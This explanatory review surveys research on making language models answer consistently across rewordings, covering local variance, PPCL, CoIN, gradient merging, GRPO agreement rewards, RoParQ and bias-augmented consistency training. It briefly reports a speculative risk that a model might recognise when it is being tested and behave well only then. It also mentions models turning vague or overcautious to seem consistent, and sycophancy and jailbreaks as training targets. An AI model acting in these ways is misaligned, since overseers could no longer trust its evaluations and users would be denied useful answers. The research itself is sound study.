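The most thorough comparison of these approaches is Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Sadrieh trained four models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) on 48 datasets covering tasks such as question answering, summarization and sentiment classification. The 11 test datasets cover kinds of task missing from training, such as judging whether one statement follows from another. Each test dataset has 5 to 15 human-written wordings. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the right answer appears in the model's answer in the right order.

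Earlier researchers often compared the best wording of a task with the worst. Sadrieh argues that this misses most of the problem, because the best wording for one question can be the worst for another. *Local variance* measures how much the score on a single question changes with the wording. If a question has scores s₁, …, sₖ under k wordings, and their mean is s̄, its variance is

v = (1/k) × [(s₁ − s̄)² + … + (sₖ − s̄)²]

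A model's local variance is v averaged over the questions in each dataset, then over the datasets. When answers are either right or wrong, v reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model answers half the wordings correctly.

A small example with two wordings shows the difference between the two views:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong | 0.25 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 0.25 |
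| 3 | Wrong | Right | 0.25 |
| 4 | Right | Right | 0 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

Wording A scores 60% and wording B scores 40%, a gap of 20 points. But the two wordings give different results on three of the five questions, so the average gap on a single question is 60 points. The gap in overall scores is only a third of this because B's success on question 3 cancels one of its failures. The hidden share is 1 − 20/60, or 67%.

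In the thesis, the hidden share averaged 54% across the models and test datasets. It was above 70% on two kinds of test and only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few wordings did badly on nearly every question. A developer who replaced every bad wording with the best one would therefore leave much of the sensitivity in place. The exact figure depends on the measure, which uses the gap between the highest and lowest score on each question, so one failure among 15 wordings counts as much as seven.

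Question 5 has no variance because the model gets it wrong under every wording. To avoid rewarding this, Sadrieh mainly reports a conditional local variance, which leaves out such questions. Leaving out question 5 raises the local variance in the example from 0.15 to about 0.19. The figures below use the conditional version.

### Four ways to use the extra wordings

The simplest method is to train the model on several wordings of each question, always with the right answer. Sadrieh tried three schedules. The first shuffles all the questions and wordings together. The second uses a single wording throughout each *batch* (the group of examples the model processes together), similar to the schedule in PAFT. The third puts every wording of a question in the same batch. The other methods mostly build on this third schedule.

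**PPCL**, or prompt perturbation consistency learning, adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between wordings. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, designed it for voice assistants, which have to turn a request such as "wake me up at five am this week" into an alarm with a time and a date. They compared each original request with a version that contained synonyms, words that sound alike, or a full paraphrase. The penalty is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of probabilities, p and q, that the model gives to the possible output tokens:

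JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p(t) × log[p(t)/m(t)] over all tokens t, and measures how far p is from the average m. The divergence between p and q is zero if they are the same. If one wording gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and another gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.10. If the second wording instead gives "yes" 10% and "no" 90%, it rises to 0.37. The training objective adds this penalty to the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, so PPCL, unlike swarm distillation, still trains the model toward the right answer. With more than two wordings, Sadrieh averaged the divergence over all pairs.

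**CoIN**, or contrastive instruction tuning, works on the model's internal representations instead of its predictions. For each question, it takes the *hidden state*, the list of numbers inside the model, at the last token of the answer. It then compares this state, h, with the state h⁺ for the same question under another wording and with two states h⁻ for a different question that has a different answer. One of those two uses the same wording as h, so the model can't succeed by grouping requests that merely look alike. The loss is

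−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small when h is much closer to h⁺ than to either h⁻.

**Prompt-TIES** and **Prompt-DARE** are Sadrieh's own methods, and they change how the model learns from a batch. For each weight, training computes a *gradient*, which measures how much and in which direction changing that weight would change the loss. Training normally averages the gradients from all the examples. On Llama 1B, Sadrieh found that at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and that averaging reduced the overall size of the gradient by about a fifth. With five wordings and random directions, at least two would disagree on 94% of the weights, so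 the conflict is milder than the 57% figure suggests.

Prompt-TIES first computes a separate gradient for each wording, then combines them in three steps:

1. It trims each wording's gradient by setting the smallest 20% of its entries to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up what remains and elects the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the entries with that sign and ignores the others.

Suppose five wordings give one weight the gradients +0.6, +0.4, +0.01, −0.3 and −0.2. The ordinary average is about +0.10. If trimming removes the +0.01, the remaining entries sum to +0.5, so the elected sign is positive. Prompt-TIES then averages +0.6 and +0.4 to get +0.5, about five times the ordinary average. Prompt-DARE drops 20% of the entries at random instead of the smallest ones, scales up the rest to compensate, and then elects a sign in the same way. Both methods need more memory than ordinary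 training because they keep one gradient per wording.

### Higher scores or steadier answers

The first table gives the average score on the unseen tasks, out of 100.

| Training method | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset | 48.1 | 52.1 | 63.8 | 58.5 |
| Mixed wordings, shuffled | 52.2 | 54.8 | 65.8 | 59.9 |
| Mixed wordings, one at a time | 54.0 | 53.9 | 64.9 | 58.0 |
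| Mixed wordings, all in one batch | 50.4 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 56.1 |
| PPCL | 52.1 | 51.1 | 65.5 | 56.9 |
| CoIN | 51.0 | 54.5 | 64.3 | 59.4 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 54.1 | 64.3 | 55.0 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 54.0 | 63.7 | 54.6 |

Training on shuffled wordings gave the highest scores on three of the four models, while the one-at-a-time schedule did best on Llama 1B. Shuffling added 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on the first wording of each dataset. It added 2.3 to 12.4 points on new questions from the training tasks when they used wordings the model had trained on. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having seen the wordings before.

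The gains may also come partly from extra training, since a model that sees every question in five wordings takes about five times as many training steps. Sadrieh reports that longer training didn't help in early tests, but the main comparison doesn't control for the number of steps.

Training on one well-chosen wording did not work as well as training on many. For each dataset, Sadrieh found the wording on which the shuffled model had done best and trained Llama 1B on that wording alone. That model scored 44.9, lower than one trained on whichever wording came first. The two small models also had the same best wording on only about 30% of the datasets.

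The second table gives the local variance on the same unseen tasks, where lower is steadier.

| Training method | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset | 0.149 | 0.133 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Mixed wordings, shuffled | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mixed wordings, one at a time | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Mixed wordings, all in one batch | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
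| PPCL | 0.124 | 0.143 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| CoIN | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.033 |

On the two small models, merging the gradients made answers steadier, roughly halving local variance, but modestly lowered scores. Prompt-TIES scored 2.2 points below shuffled wordings on Llama 1B and 0.7 points below on Qwen 0.6B.

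The size of this improvement depends heavily on how one scores the answers. If a question counts as solvable only when at least one wording earns the full score, Prompt-TIES lowers local variance by 25% on Llama 1B and 35% on Qwen 0.6B, compared with the same schedule without merging. Sadrieh also ran a version of the test that takes the answer option with the highest probability instead of having the model write an answer, and there the reductions are only 11% and 2%. Sadrieh prefers written answers because that is what users get, and argues that comparing options can hide sensitivity to wording. But on Llama 1B, local variance is higher with the option comparison, so hidden sensitivity can't fully explain the smaller improvement.

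Merging lost its advantage on the 8B models. Sadrieh had trained these with *low-rank adapters*, which save memory by keeping the original weights fixed and training two small matrices whose product is added to them. Sadrieh suggests that sign voting can't resolve the conflicts between wordings here, because earlier researchers found that separately trained adapters don't share a common set of coordinates. That explanation is uncertain, since all the wordings in this experiment update the same two matrices. Model size could also be responsible, since only the large models used adapters and they had much less local variance to remove.

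The wording still mattered a great deal after this training. Averaged over the methods, the gap between the best and worst wording was 34% of the average score on Llama 8B and 57% on Llama 1B. Not all of these wordings are strict paraphrases, though. One wording of a sentiment task might ask for "Positive" or "Negative" and another for "Good" or "Bad", so a model can fail by using the wrong label. When Sadrieh tested only wordings that share the same expected answers, the gap for Llama 8B with shuffled training shrank from 22 points to 7, and for Llama 1B from 31 points to 13. Using fewer wordings narrows the gap by itself, but the answer format probably accounts for a good part of the drop.

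### Consistently wrong about an engagement

Sadrieh inspected six questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect, under seven wordings each. These were the questions on which Llama 1B's answers had varied most after shuffled training. The table shows how many wordings led to the right answer.

| Situation | Shuffled wordings | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|
| A man receives a parking ticket | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
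| Someone's view of a movie screen is blocked | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| A bride gets cold feet | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Someone spends the day at the pool | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| A girl finds a bug in her cereal | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| A couple gets engaged | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

In the last question, the model had to choose whether a newly engaged couple planned a wedding or took some time apart. After shuffled training, it chose the wedding under three of the seven wordings. With Prompt-TIES, it chose time apart under all seven, so rephrasing the question no longer led it to the correct answer.

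This counts as an improvement under local variance, because the question's variance falls from about 0.24 to zero. The conditional version excludes the question, since the model no longer gets it right under any wording, but its average also falls because the question used to have one of the highest variances. A developer who trains for low local variance should therefore also count the questions that the model used to answer correctly under some wordings and now gets wrong under all of them.

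Overall, the number of right answers rose from 20 to 29 out of 42, so the change helped more than it hurt. But six questions are too few to show how often it does harm. They also make the gain in consistency look larger than it is, because Sadrieh picked them for the shuffled model's inconsistent answers, and almost any other model would probably answer them more consistently.

### Why the agreement didn't carry over

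PPCL made predictions more similar across wordings on the tasks it trained on, but not on unseen tasks. The fairest comparison is with the schedule that puts all wordings in one batch, since PPCL uses the same schedule and adds the penalty. On new questions from the training tasks, PPCL's divergence at the first token of the answer was 6% lower on Llama 1B and 18% lower on Llama 8B. On unseen tasks, it was 8% and 6% higher. On the Qwen models, PPCL didn't have the lowest divergence even on the training tasks.

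This doesn't contradict the original results. Qiang and colleagues reported that PPCL recovered 59% of the performance lost to rewording in identifying what the user wanted, and 69% in picking out details such as times and dates. It also did better than simply adding reworded examples, while using a tenth as many. But they trained and tested on the same kind of task, which matches how a voice assistant with a fixed list of commands is used, but not a general chatbot.

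PPCL had the lowest local variance of any method on Llama 8B. But its predictions on unseen tasks were no closer together than those of the same schedule without the penalty, so something other than the penalty may have helped. One possibility is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step. Sadrieh chose it separately for each kind of loss, and on this model used twice the rate for PPCL as for ordinary mixed wordings.

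CoIN separated questions by meaning very well at the last token of the answer, where its loss applies, but much less at the end of the prompt, before the model begins to answer. In actual use, only the separation before the answer can affect what the model writes. Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the end of the prompt and retrained the two small models. Separation there rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama 1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen 0.6B. But the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama 1B and 4.4 on Qwen 0.6B, and local variance stayed the same or got slightly worse. Across methods, models that separated prompts better had tended to score higher, but training for separation didn't raise scores.

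These results cover one version of each method, and Sadrieh tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty on only one model, so a better-tuned version could score higher. Still, both methods take extra work to set up, and shuffled wordings matched or beat their average scores on all four models.

### When one wording is enough

Ordinary fine-tuning on a single instruction can also reduce prompt sensitivity. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage from a web search answers a query. Each training run used one instruction and 10,000 query-passage pairs. Choi then tested the model with ten other instructions for the same task, which GPT-5.5 had drafted and a person had screened. Choi scored how well the model ordered the top ten search results, from 0 to 1, and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of this score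 across the ten instructions.

The first training instruction was to judge whether the passage answers the query. The second added a strict definition, under which a passage that only touches on the topic is irrelevant. Choi repeated every training run three times with different random settings.

| Model | Sensitivity before training | After training on the short instruction | After training on the strict instruction |
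|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training lowered sensitivity by 67% to 71% on the smallest model and by 54% to 57% on the middle one. On the 8B model, neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The difference between the two instructions was more reliable, because the strict one left the model more sensitive than the short one in all three runs. A third instruction, also with explicit criteria, gave almost the same result as the strict one. The average score improved in every case, even the one where sensitivity appeared to rise.

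The effect of the training instruction did not hold for every model of similar size. Google's Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral-7B showed none.

Choi's results and Sadrieh's finding that models trained on one wording were usually among the most sensitive can both be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. Choi compared a model before and after training on the task it would be tested on, while Sadrieh compared trained models with each other on tasks they had never seen. Training on one wording could help a great deal even if training on several helps more.

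PAFT reports both comparisons for the same model, LLaMA3-8B. Before training, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.4 points across the test instructions. Training on one human-designed instruction cut this to 4.8, and training on many cut it to 1.6. LLaMA3-8B started out far more sensitive to wording than the Qwen model of the same size in Choi's experiment, which had already been through general instruction training. This may be why training on one wording helped LLaMA3-8B but did little for the Qwen model.

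Choi's measure uses the average score under each instruction, so it also has the limitation that Sadrieh describes and can't show whether answers to individual queries became steadier.

The two studies agree that the scoring method can change the conclusion. In a second experiment, Choi trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. When the model wrote its answer, sensitivity rose after training from 0.0121 to 0.0141 with one instruction and 0.0171 with another. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 and 0.0138, respectively. Formatting mistakes can't explain the difference, since more than 99% of the written answers were permitted ones. Developers checking whether training has made an application steadier should therefore score answers in the form the application will use.

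Neither study tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters. In Choi's experiment, the larger Qwen models were much steadier before fine-tuning, so they had less to gain. The leading models of 2026 may have even less to gain from training on extra wordings of familiar tasks, but it could still be worthwhile because they still fail on individual questions. Neither study tested training without an answer key, whether through swarm distillation or reinforcement learning that rewards agreement.

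## Rewarding a model for giving every paraphrase the same answer

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for giving the same answer to every paraphrase of a request. This doesn't require an answer key, so a developer can use it for requests with no single right answer, such as career advice.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which researchers first developed for mathematics, suits this kind of reward because it already judges answers in groups. It compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

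advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

### Rewarding equal amounts of information

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used GRPO to make a model's advice more consistent. They have businesses in mind, where two employees who ask about the same policy in different words should get the same information. They present the method as a remedy for any harmless change in wording, but their experiment covers only pairs of questions that differ in the asker's stated gender, such as a request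 for college recommendations that ends in "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". They leave paraphrases to future work.

The reward measures information by *Shannon entropy*:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the answer's symbols that are v. Entropy is high when an answer uses many different symbols about equally often. The reward R combines a score for high entropy with a score for a small entropy gap between the answers to the two versions:

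H_norm = (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

F_norm = 1 − (average gap / largest gap)

R = αH_norm + βF_norm, where α + β = 1

Two answers therefore count as equally informative if their entropies match, whatever they recommend. "Buy index funds now" and "Avoid index funds now" each contain four different words, so their word entropies are identical and the gap is zero. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025), where the same three researchers introduced the measure, defines it over words in the text but computes it from characters in the algorithm, so it is unclear which the measure uses. Character entropy would reveal even less about content, because letter frequencies are similar in most English text.

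Suppose the model writes two answers to each version, forming two pairs, and both weights are 0.5. The entropies range from 4.1 to 4.6, and the largest gap between a male and a female answer is 0.5.

| Answer | Entropy | H_norm | F_norm | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, male version | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +1.10 |
| Pair 1, female version | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.73 |
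| Pair 2, male version | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.37 |
| Pair 2, female version | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.46 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.27. Training makes both answers in pair 1 more likely because their entropies are higher and closer together.

This calculation gives each pair its own F_norm, whereas the published formula averages the gaps over the group. If all four answers received that average, subtracting the group's mean would cancel it, and only the score for high entropy would affect training. Prabhune and colleagues do not say which version they ran.

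They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, for 250 steps on questions about jobs and investments. The questions come from a set of 870 that they had collected from Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch and rewritten in male and female versions. They compared the trained model with the original on questions not used in training. The table shows average entropy and the probability that a gap at least that large would arise by chance.

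| Questions | Model | Male version | Female version | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Original | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | Trained | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments | Original | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments | Trained | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Both gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training. The results for individual questions are even weaker. The average gap fell from 0.027 to 0.015 on 25 job questions, but only from 0.036 to 0.030 on 26 investment questions, and half of those had a larger gap after training. Three of the 51 questions had a significant gap before training and two did afterwards. Chance alone would produce two or three, so there was little measurable inconsistency to remove. The original model is also the only baseline, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO works better than ordinary fine-tuning.

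*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) provides better evidence that comparing answers can reduce unwanted differences. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models more helpful but also made their responses differ more when only irrelevant demographic details in the request changed. This was partly because the model that scored the responses was also sensitive to those details. Adding an objective that compared the responses to both versions of a request reduced the differences and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

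### Rewarding answers that share words

Hamman, Zhu and colleagues applied GRPO to actual paraphrases in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). Their system finds relevant documents and has a model answer from them. For each question, the model writes four answers to each of six paraphrases, or 24 in total. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the 20 answers to the other five paraphrases. Computing this in full would take 480 comparisons per question, so they compare each answer with a random three of the 20, which takes 72.

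They measure similarity with *BLEU*, a score from machine translation. In its simplest form, it is the share of an answer's words that also appear in the other answer, with a penalty if the answer is shorter. BLEU comes closer than entropy to comparing content, but the two sentences about index funds would still score 0.75, since three of their four words match. BLEU takes so little compute that it can run hundreds of times per training step. Replacing it with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meaning, gave about the same consistency and accuracy but used 37% more GPU power.

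For short factual questions, Hamman and colleagues added a reward for matching the known answer. The table shows results for the two rewards separately, for Qwen 2.5-3B on TriviaQA. "Exact" means the reply is only the correct answer, and "contained" means the correct answer appears somewhere in the reply. Another model judged consistency.

| Reward used in training | Exact | Contained | Consistency |
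|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Hamman and colleagues cite the rise from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that rewarding agreement improves accuracy even without an answer key. But the share of replies that contained the correct answer rose by only one percentage point, so most of that gain probably came from shorter replies rather than better knowledge. The two rewards worked much better together than either did alone.

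Hamman and colleagues used only the agreement reward for questions that need long answers. On ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and the share of answers that a larger model judged correct rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but the share judged correct fell from 61% to 59%. Hamman and colleagues suggest that correct answers are easier to reproduce across wordings than invented ones, so a reward for agreement tends to favor correct answers. A majority vote helps for the same reason when a model is usually right.

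The gains also carried over to new questions. A model trained on Natural Questions reached 69.5% consistency on ELI5 with no loss of accuracy. Sadrieh's penalty for differing predictions did not carry over to unseen tasks, but those tasks differed more from the training tasks than ELI5 does from Natural Questions.

### RoParQ: checking the answer against a paraphrase

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) combines training with restating. Choi took multiple-choice questions from four existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a paraphrase of every question. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the answer options in eight orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings. About a third of the questions remained, 3,134 on general knowledge and 7,140 on math.

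Choi's consistency measure, XParaCon, starts with a model's accuracy on each of a question's three wordings. It takes the standard deviation of the three, averages this over all questions and converts the result to a logarithmic scale:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A rise of one point means the average standard deviation has halved. Like local variance, the measure counts a question the model always gets wrong as perfectly consistent. Before training, Mistral-7B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B on the math questions (2.73 against 1.92), even though it got 34% of them right and Llama got 74%.

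Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to paraphrase the question, check that the same option is still correct, and then answer. The table shows results before and after training, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | XParaCon | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
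| Mistral-7B | General | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Math | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Math | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Accuracy and consistency rose together in four of the six cases. On math, Llama gained consistency but lost accuracy, while Mistral did the opposite.

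Like the gains on Sadrieh's six COPA questions, Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated, because the test contains only questions that Llama had answered inconsistently. The general-knowledge gains for Mistral and Qwen are more trustworthy, but smaller.

Choi trained only these three small models, so the results do not show whether larger ones would benefit. Without this training, larger models were mostly steadier than smaller ones. Llama's XParaCon on general knowledge was 3.22 with 70 billion parameters and 3.27 with 405 billion. Training the small models closed about 40% of the gap with their mid-sized relatives for Llama and Mistral, and 25% for Qwen.

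The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of training and restating. The trained models received a prompt to paraphrase the question first, while the untrained models received an ordinary one. Running the untrained models with the paraphrasing prompt would show how much the training added. The trained models also still write a paraphrase for every question, so they have the delay that distillation removes.

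### When two wordings ask for different things

Rewarding agreement assumes that the paraphrases mean the same thing. Suppose a project has ten risks, three of them serious. "List the risks" should get all ten, but "List the main risks" should get only the three serious ones. A paraphrase generator could easily treat these requests as equivalent.

The BLEU reward would then penalize the right answers. If each risk is a single word, the list of ten scores 0.30 against the list of three, because three of its ten words match. The list of three scores 0.10 against the list of ten, because BLEU heavily penalizes short answers. If the model gave the same list both times, both answers would score 1. Training could teach the model to ignore the word "main", and a user who wanted a short list would get all ten risks. The model could also learn to list three risks for both requests, which might be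 worse because a user who wanted all ten wouldn't know that seven were missing.

Hamman and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated their paraphrases. One paraphrase turned a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the model answered 37.0% of the original questions correctly but only 27.4% of such paraphrases. When they gave the paraphrasing model the correct answer and required every paraphrase to have that same answer, accuracy rose to 36.4%. This fix needs an answer key, but a main attraction of rewarding agreement is that it doesn't need one. They did not use the fix for the long-answer questions, where they report the problem did not arise.

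Another safeguard is to have a model check the paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this when training *guard models*, which judge whether a chatbot's responses are safe. But the check can fail because, as Wahle points out, models sometimes treat texts with different meanings as paraphrases. A model that overlooks the word "main" when writing a paraphrase may overlook it again when checking the paraphrase.

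Even with perfect paraphrases, training might make a model less responsive to small changes in general. The closest evidence comes from older text classifiers that judged whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences are paraphrases. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) distinguish fickle models, which change their answer after a harmless edit, from obstinate models, which keep their answer after an edit that should change it. They found that training against fickleness alone can make a model more obstinate. They proposed training on both kinds of edit so that the model learns which differences matter.

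The two qualities don't have to conflict. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that match pictures with captions. Some were both steady under paraphrase and good at noticing when a caption's meaning had changed, while others were poor at both. The study compared existing models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model for consistency.

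Prabhune and colleagues, Hamman and colleagues, and Choi did not test whether their trained models still responded to edits that change the meaning. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test that would suit RoParQ. The test rewrites a multiple-choice question as little as possible so that a different option becomes correct, then checks whether the model switches to that option. A model that had learned to ignore small differences would keep its old answer. Running this test before and after consistency training would show whether the training made the model less responsive to changes in meaning.

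### The case for making consistency a goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train for consistency much more widely. By self-consistency they mean that a model's responses to related inputs fit together, not the voting method of the same name. Their main argument is that ordinary training scores each response by itself, but some failures are visible only when one compares responses. For example, a model's praise for an essay may look reasonable until the model criticizes the same essay for a user who says they dislike it. They doubt that more data will solve this, because developers have already used much of the available text and the failures persist. The RoParQ results only partly support their position, since larger models were mostly steadier without special training, though none was perfect.

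The framework also covers cases where answers should differ. A developer specifies a relation R between two inputs and a relation S that should hold between the outputs whenever R holds. The score φ is −1 if R holds but S doesn't, and 0 otherwise. For paraphrases, R means that the inputs ask the same thing, and S means that the answers are equivalent. For other pairs, S can require a specific difference, such as opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. Training maximizes the usual objective plus a weighted average of φ. Including the usual objective keeps the model from succeeding just by being consistent.

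The risks example shows how hard it can be to choose S. One could require every item in the list of main risks to appear in the full list. The correct answers satisfy this rule, but so do two identical lists. Requiring the list of main risks to be shorter would rule out identical lists, but they are correct when all of a project's risks are serious.

Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty from specifying good answers to specifying good relations. They reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is easier than writing a consistent one, and that language models can do the judging at scale. This is plausible for clear contradictions but less convincing for near-paraphrases, which often changed the meaning in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues.

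They also warn that a model could become consistent by being vague or overly cautious, since such answers rarely contradict each other. They recommend also rewarding helpfulness and specificity, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behavior. Hamman and colleagues got their best results by combining rewards for agreement and accuracy, which fits this advice.

Consistency could also make a model rigid where it should adapt to context. Pres and colleagues regard this as an open question. They argue that losing some accuracy could be worthwhile in high-stakes uses if the model could reliably explain its behavior. Their argument supports consistency between a model's explanations and its actions, but it doesn't justify giving the same answer to two different requests.

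Pres and colleagues' most speculative concern is that a model under strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately should be easier to oversee, and might even report an intention to deceive. This depends on the self-descriptions being honest, and they acknowledge that consistent behavior doesn't guarantee honesty. They therefore recommend testing such models for deception and for awareness of being tested.

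## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt

A reward for consistent answers gives every paraphrase of a request equal weight, so it can pull good answers towards bad ones. When two versions of a prompt differ only by a misleading remark, the developer usually knows which one the model handles better. Training can then use the model's behavior on the clean prompt, without the remark, as the standard and change only its behavior on the wrapped prompt, which includes it. Researchers have mostly tested this on disguised harmful requests and on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong.

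### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT). A sum that Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use as an example shows how it works:

1. The model gets the clean prompt, "What is 2+2?", with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. It picks B.
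2. The developer puts a misleading remark in front of the question: "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give its earlier answer, B, to this wrapped prompt.

The loss is −log P(B), where P(B) is the probability the model gives B after reading the wrapped prompt. If the remark has lowered that probability to 60%, the loss is 0.51, and it falls to 0.05 once training has raised the probability to 95%. For a longer answer, the loss is the sum over all its tokens, so the model learns to reproduce its whole original reasoning as well as the final letter.

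If the model had answered 5 on the clean prompt, BCT would reinforce the mistake by training it to answer 5 even when a user correctly suggested 4.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 questions, half with written reasoning. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right, because they wanted the model to ignore suggestions rather than avoid them. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. On question sets outside the training data, training reduced this difference from 23 percentage points to 3. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers to prompts without misleading remarks reduced it to 16, so about a third of the improvement came from something other than pairing misleading prompts with answers to clean ones.

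The training also reduced the average effect of eight kinds of influence that it had not included, though by less, from 43 points to 27, against 38 for the comparison model. The effect of a worked example with a wrong label dropped from 36 to 10, but a written argument for a wrong answer still moved the model by 59 points, down from 67. Training had almost no impact on how much the model was influenced by the order of two answers it had to compare. BCT has no obvious way to target that problem directly, because two answers always come in some order, so no clean prompt exists.

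GPT-3.5 lost little general ability, perhaps because half of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions with the model's own responses. Its accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake, where the text that looks like a misleading cue is part of the request.

Training the model to ignore opinions did not make its answers more consistent when questions were reworded. Chua and colleagues gave it ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured how much its answers varied using entropy, which is zero if all ten agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after. A developer who wants both kinds of consistency therefore probably has to train for both.

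### Matching the model's internal activations

Irpan and colleagues at Google proposed a second method, *activation consistency training* (ACT), which, like CoIN, works on the numbers inside the model instead of its answers. These numbers, called *activations*, form a list for every token at each layer and encode what the model has computed about that token so far. In the wrapped prompt, "What is 2+2?" follows the user's remark, so attention can bring information about the remark into the question's activations. ACT trains the model to process the question as if the remark were absent.

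The loss is the average, over all layers and all tokens in the shared ending of the two prompts, of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

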